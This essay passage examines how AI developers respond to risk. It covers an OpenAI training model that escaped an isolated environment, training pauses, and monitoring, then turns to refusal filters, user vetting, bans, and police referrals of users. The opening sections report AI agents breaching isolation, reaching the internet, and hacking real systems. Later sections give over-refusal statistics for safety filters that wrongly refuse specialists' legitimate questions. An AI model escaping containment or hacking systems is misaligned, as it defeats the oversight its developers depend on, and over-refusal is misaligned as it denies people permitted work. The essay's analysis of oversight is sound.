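On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The new system's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

This incident is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because the monitors had to detect an escape that nobody had already studied, and a person had to respond. The incident reached someone who could act on it after 18 minutes. In May, by contrast, a team had noticed agents on the internet, and six weeks later the leaders who restarted the tests still didn't know about the message board.

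One detected escape is weak evidence of how many the monitors catch. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, detecting the only known case is compatible with the monitors catching as few as 5% of escapes. Even that figure is too favourable, because an escape the monitors missed might never have become known. OpenAI could learn more by staging escapes without telling the responders and counting how many they found.

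The incident also shows that OpenAI's prevention was still incomplete, because a model got out even after the company had spent much of August tightening the isolation of its training environments. Monitoring is most useful when prevention is incomplete, but a company that relies on it should expect some escapes to be too quick for anyone to stop.

OpenAI's 11-day pause after one escape is easier to justify as a repair that protects all the runs than as a reaction to the one that raised the alert. If the cause had been peculiar to one run, stopping that run would have been enough. But runs often share the same network settings, so the gap that one model finds may be open to all of them. If 50 runs share a gap and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious incident before staff can close it, the chance of at least one incident is about 22%.

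Nobody outside the company can say whether the pause prevented an attack, since most 11-day periods pass without one. A better measure would be how often models escape the repaired environment in later tests.

### Pausing more than one run

OpenAI had already paused much of its work in the summer. Immediately after the July breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited, more secure way of running code and decided separately about each type of work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run.

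OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gives no figure, so outsiders cannot compare the delay with the harm it might have prevented. Still, OpenAI paused far more work in August than it would have needed to in June, when only one hacking test was in question.

It is hard to say how much of the August pause was a response to the breach, because OpenAI also had other reasons to pause. It had early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Sam Altman, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, also gave as a reason that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". If misalignment was the main reason, tighter isolation alone would not have been enough to justify restarting.

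Besides requiring isolation, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations before its largest run, to test the safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. This is a good use of a pause, but it works only if the larger model behaves like the smaller ones, and a larger model may get around safeguards that smaller ones couldn't.

A developer can also watch for trends during a run instead of waiting for a severe alert. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour as training proceeds and using the results to help decide whether to continue or change a run. In the training that preceded the July attack, such a record might have given weeks of warning. Developers would need to set the level that triggers a pause in advance, because there is no obvious day to stop when the rise is gradual. OpenAI says it is introducing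 such thresholds, some for immediate containment and others for changes before the next run.

After the Hugging Face attack that summer, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

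Anthropic thus chose what to pause mainly by the type of task, while OpenAI's two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release. Pausing only the riskiest tasks disrupts less work because ordinary training can continue, but developers may not know which tasks those are. At OpenAI, the agent that posted the first message on the board in May was looking for a missing file from a protein database, not taking a hacking test. A pause limited to hacking tasks would have let that training continue, along with the habits that agents later used against Hugging Face.

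## Restricting users of AI for what they might do

A developer that pauses a training run by mistake mostly wastes its own money. If it mistakenly bans a user or reports them to the police, it hurts someone who has done no harm, had no say in the threshold for acting and may never see the evidence. Users therefore need a way to appeal.

Mistakes about people are also harder to find. An engineer can take a pump apart and see that it was sound, but whether a person would have attacked someone depends on choices he had not yet made. If the police detain a man and no attack follows, nobody can show that he was harmless, just as doctors can't tell which patients they overdiagnosed.

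### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to read this is that convicting an innocent person does ten times as much harm as acquitting a guilty one. If *p* is the probability of guilt, the expected harm is 10(1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting. Convicting is better only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

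Refusing to answer one question does far less harm than convicting someone, so it requires far less certainty. Suppose restricting a dangerous user prevents 1,000 units of harm on average, and restricting a harmless user causes the amount shown in the second column. All these values are invented.

| Measure | Harm to a harmless user | Act if the probability of danger is above | Harmless users restricted per dangerous one, at most |
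|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Withhold a feature until the user passes vetting | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| Ban the account | 100 | 9% | 10 |
| Send police to search the home | 1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| Convict and imprison | 10,000 | 91% | 0.1 |

The first four thresholds are lower when the danger is greater, because a correct restriction then prevents more harm. Courts don't lower the last one, so prosecutors must prove a murder as thoroughly as a theft, partly because the sentence for murder is longer, which makes convicting the wrong person worse too.

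### Refusing a request

The warning sign that triggers a refusal is usually the content of the request or of the model's draft answer. A false positive normally wastes a few minutes of the user's time. Users can rarely make a formal appeal, but they can explain what they want or look elsewhere.

Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it used to protect Claude Opus 4, have the best-documented error rates. It trains them on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that they raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from January 2026, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on such traffic. The newer system screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger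 filter, which evaluates the question and answer together.

Out of a million harmless requests, the number wrongly refused would fall from about 3,800 to about 500. If there were also ten dangerous requests and each filter caught them all, the share of refusals that were correct would rise from 0.3% to 2%. Both figures are above the invented threshold of 0.1%, so even the older filter would have been worth using.

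Specialists' questions are wrongly flagged far more often than the average suggests. The 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. A chemist who asked 20 graduate-level questions a day would have about five wrongly flagged. The rate for ordinary traffic would barely reflect this, because such questions would add less than 0.03 percentage points if they made up one request in 1,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes these mistakes more to the filters' limited ability than to the method, since larger filters generally made fewer of them for the same level of protection.

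Biologists have a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Anthropic models refused to deal with biological sequences, some of them toxins and others harmless:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins than Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Its refusals have a likelihood ratio of 11.5, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet 5, so they are much better evidence of danger. Haiku 4.5 refused hardly any harmless sequences, but it refused no toxins either. *BioFirewall* points out that a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a toxin, because a model may refuse a whole subject without examining the sequence. The test used a chosen set of sequences, so the 38% figure for Sonnet 5 doesn't measure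 how often it refuses biologists' everyday requests.

In computer security, attackers and defenders often ask the same questions because both need to find flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work. OpenAI may block an answer or send a suspicious request to a less capable model. Rerouting the request is milder than refusing it, but a defender may still get a worse answer than he needs.

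### Limiting a feature to vetted users

A developer can reduce these errors by finding out who is asking. Anthropic has offered exemptions from its biology filters to organisations it has vetted, and in December 2025 OpenAI announced a trusted access programme that would give qualifying cyber defence workers stronger capabilities than the public gets. In both cases the restriction applies by default, without any sign that the user is dangerous, and users can have it lifted by showing who they are and what their work is for.

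Vetting works by changing the base rate. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask advanced questions about viruses is dangerous, but only one in a million of those with a verified post at a research institute. If a question is then flagged, and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 11.5, the probability that the person asking is dangerous is about 0.1% for a member of the public and 0.001% for a member of the institute's staff. Refusing to answer can therefore be justified for the public but not for staff who ask the same question.

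The false positives are legitimate users who can't prove they are legitimate. A student, a retired virologist or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no institution to vouch for them, and people in poor countries may find it harder to produce the required documents. They can apply again with better proof, but they may have to give a company their identity papers, and a security flaw may go unfixed while they wait.

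Developers can also check a user's credentials more easily than their intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although some scientists doubt that the evidence proves it. He would have passed almost any check of his expertise. Developers therefore still need to monitor vetted users, perhaps with a higher threshold for restricting them.

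Age can serve as a crude way to vet users. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, a French news report, describes OpenAI's plan to stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons and security systems, even if they show no violent intent. OpenAI estimates age partly from behaviour, so some adults will lose access too. The rule restricts many harmless people, but each loses little and none is accused of anything. A ban for suspected violence affects fewer people but harms each of them more.

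### Banning an account

A ban usually follows a pattern of activity. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account, then trained staff read the conversation in context and consider how the user has behaved over time. If they find a serious enough violation, they try to cut off access immediately and may close the user's other accounts. Users can appeal a ban.

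A mistaken ban harms some users much more than others. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to a competitor in a minute, while someone who has built a business on one company's model may lose income. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user writes that OpenAI disabled both his accounts, one of which he used to run a small program that wrote scripts for short videos. He says the company rejected his appeal within seconds, so he doubts that a person read it. Nobody has verified his story, and he may have left something out. But an appeal that reruns the original automated check will repeat most of its mistakes.

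Appeals can also restore access to someone dangerous. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that its systems flagged her former partner's account for activity involving "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended the account and then restored it after a human review. He kept harassing her, according to the lawsuit, and police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* adds that she had reported him to OpenAI two months earlier. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, the reviewer should have treated her report as a second, largely independent warning sign.

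A ban may be too severe a response to a first warning sign, and it may not stop a real attacker, who can open another account or use another company's model. OpenAI has therefore added milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person, and if that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may suspend the account temporarily. Because a mistaken suspension does less harm than a mistaken ban, OpenAI can suspend an account on weaker evidence.

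### Telling the police

OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Before doing so, staff investigate further using structured criteria, and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI's policy describes appeals against its own enforcement decisions, but not against referrals to police. A user may first learn of a referral when officers arrive, and must then contest whatever the police do.

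What they do next varies enormously, as four cases from 2026 illustrate.

- In November a South Korean man, angry at the answers he was getting from Anthropic's Claude, threatened to blow up the company's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, and eight days after the message police searched his home, with a tactical unit on hand. They found nothing dangerous. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that they closed the case, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) says they were still considering charges. The man said he had been joking.
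- In August a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive and wrote that he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest him.
- In September a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. She had called the conversation a diary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.
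- In June police in Brazil detained a farmer who, they allege, had discussed killing his eight-year-old son with ChatGPT over about two months. OpenAI had alerted the FBI. Son Dakika's *Brezilyalı çiftçi, ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürme planını yazınca tutuklandı* reports that police found bottles of various substances and a knotted rope in his home. He denies that he meant any harm. The authorities released him after 54 days because the investigation was slow, without charging him, and banned him from contacting his son.

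The South Korean case looks like a false positive. In the Brazilian case, the intervention may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in detention for two months needlessly. Police were still examining his phone to see whether he had done anything beyond writing.

An arrest or conviction doesn't necessarily show that a prediction of violence was correct. Florida makes it a crime to send a written threat of a mass shooting, so a court can convict someone who would never have carried one out. Anyone who counts convictions for threats as successful predictions of violence has changed the definition of the failure from carrying out an attack to making a threat.

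OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how many conversations it had searched. OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots. They may, but without outcomes for all of them, outsiders can't tell whether one in two or one in a hundred involved a real plan. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those outcomes.

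Police action could be acceptable even if only a small share of cases involve real plans. In the table, a police search needed a 50% probability of danger because it prevented harm worth 1,000. If preventing a mass shooting is worth a million on the same scale, and a search prevents one in ten planned attacks, the threshold falls to about 1%. A short visit by one officer that did a tenth of the harm and worked as well would have a threshold of 0.1%. If the police instead jail the person for two months, and this is 50 times as harmful as a search, the threshold rises to about 33%.

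A company that refers a user to the police doesn't know which of these responses will follow. It can reduce the risk of an excessive response by telling the police how uncertain it is and sending the whole conversation. The chatbot's replies can help show whether the user was describing a plan or writing a story with the chatbot. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

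### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She injured about 25 others, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

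OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had considered a referral in June 2025 but had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's threshold then required. This was a miss of the second kind, in which the sign appeared but people did not act on it strongly enough. After police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used ChatGPT despite the ban, through a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed.

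Requiring that a threat be imminent protects people who are only venting, but it also gives police less time to act. A credible threat that is eight months away doesn't qualify, and once it is imminent the police may have only hours. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the 2025 account under the new rules. The policy still uses the words "imminent and credible", so staff must now be reading them more broadly.

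OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays the *Journal*'s reporting. At the rate of late 2026, it would make more than 800 a year. More users or better detection may explain part of the rise.

The *Journal* also described a Texas teenager who used ChatGPT in long sessions to act out a shooting at his own school, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't report him, and as far as its employees know he has not hurt anyone. On the published details, his conversations look at least as alarming as those of the Tumbler Ridge killer, so it isn't obvious that the staff who wanted to call the police about the killer were right. To judge the old threshold, someone would need to follow up every case that OpenAI considered reporting but didn't,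 including those in which no violence followed.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have led them to keep guns out of the house, or they might have filed it without acting.

Outsiders can't assess the strength of the warning either, because they haven't seen the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (CityNews, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

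The province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Its first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by the state's Supreme Court. A student had told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger. No court has applied that duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), and the province's factual claims are untested. Unlike a therapist, an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and has met none of them. *Tarasoff* also shows the limits of a referral, since the therapist did alert the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go.

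### The privacy objection

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers threatened a law that would make companies report more. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. In the same article, Mike Zajko, a sociologist, said that AI companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information, and that compulsory reporting would worsen existing surveillance problems.

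OpenAI and Anthropic already scan these conversations, and their employees read some of them, so users have lost much of their privacy before anyone calls the police. But the objection to a legal duty to report users still holds, because a company that is penalized for every killer it fails to report, and not for reporting harmless people, will report almost anyone its software flags.

Widespread reporting also affects people whom nobody flags. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop telling a chatbot about them if he expects the police to find out, and then the chatbot can't encourage him to get help. The thresholds in the table include only harm to the flagged person. This omission is a good reason to require more certainty than those thresholds do, though nobody has measured how much more.

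According to Mint, OpenAI has made the narrower argument that an unannounced police visit can itself distress a young person and their family. That risk is serious for a teenager in crisis, but it is a better reason to send someone trained to talk to teenagers, where such a service exists, than to do nothing.

### Predicting violence before trial

Courts have long restricted people for what they might do. In many parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receive a risk score, calculated by formula from facts such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the pretrial detention of dangerous defendants, reasoning that it was regulation, not punishment. The government had to prove the danger at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence.

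The scores predict violence only moderately well. Studies of pretrial tools typically put the area under the ROC curve at about 0.65 to 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 released defendants would be arrested for a violent crime before their trials. A tool with an area of 0.66, and a cut-off that flags 10% of the other 9,800, will flag about 48 of the 200 along with 980 people who would not be arrested for violence. Detaining everyone it flags would mean jailing about 20 people flagged wrongly for each one flagged correctly, and would still miss 152 of the 200.

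Real results can be better than this when violence is more common, but they are still far from Blackstone's 91%. In 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica studied a tool named COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Of the people it rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% did so within two years. These tools use criminal records, while a reviewer at an AI company often has only the text of some conversations. She is therefore unlikely to predict violence much better, except when someone describes a definite plan.

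ProPublica also found that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that when two groups have different base rates, no imperfect tool can give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable positive predictions. AI companies will face the same trade-off if their filters flag groups such as novelists and teenagers more often than other users.

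Preventive detention raises a moral objection even when the predictions are accurate. A person who has not attacked anyone can still decide not to, and locking him up treats him as if he had already decided to attack. It also detains him because of what other people with similar records did. Even if a prediction correctly implies that 20% of people like him would attack someone, it gives him no way to show that he is among the 80% who wouldn't. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in 2018 that this objection is just as strong when the person has been charged with a crime, because the state has no better reason to detain a defendant than an equally dangerous person who hasn't been charged. If she is right, courts must either accept preventive detention for many more people or use it much less.

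Defenders of prediction reply that judges can't avoid it, because a judge without a score still has to guess who is dangerous, and may guess worse. In a 2018 study of New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% without more defendants failing to appear in court. Failure to appear is easier to predict than violence, and the result comes from a simulation, but it shows that a score can reduce how many people are jailed. This argument is weaker for an AI company, which doesn't have to decide about each of its users.

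Another reply compares detention with quarantine. Governments confine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, and most of us accept this if it is necessary, brief and as comfortable as possible. The comparison is imperfect, because an infected person can't choose not to be infectious, but it suggests what we owe people we restrict without blaming them. A company that suspends a researcher's account might owe the researcher a prompt review by someone who didn't make the original decision. The man whose home police searched over a joke has a stronger claim, to an apology and the removal of his name from police files.
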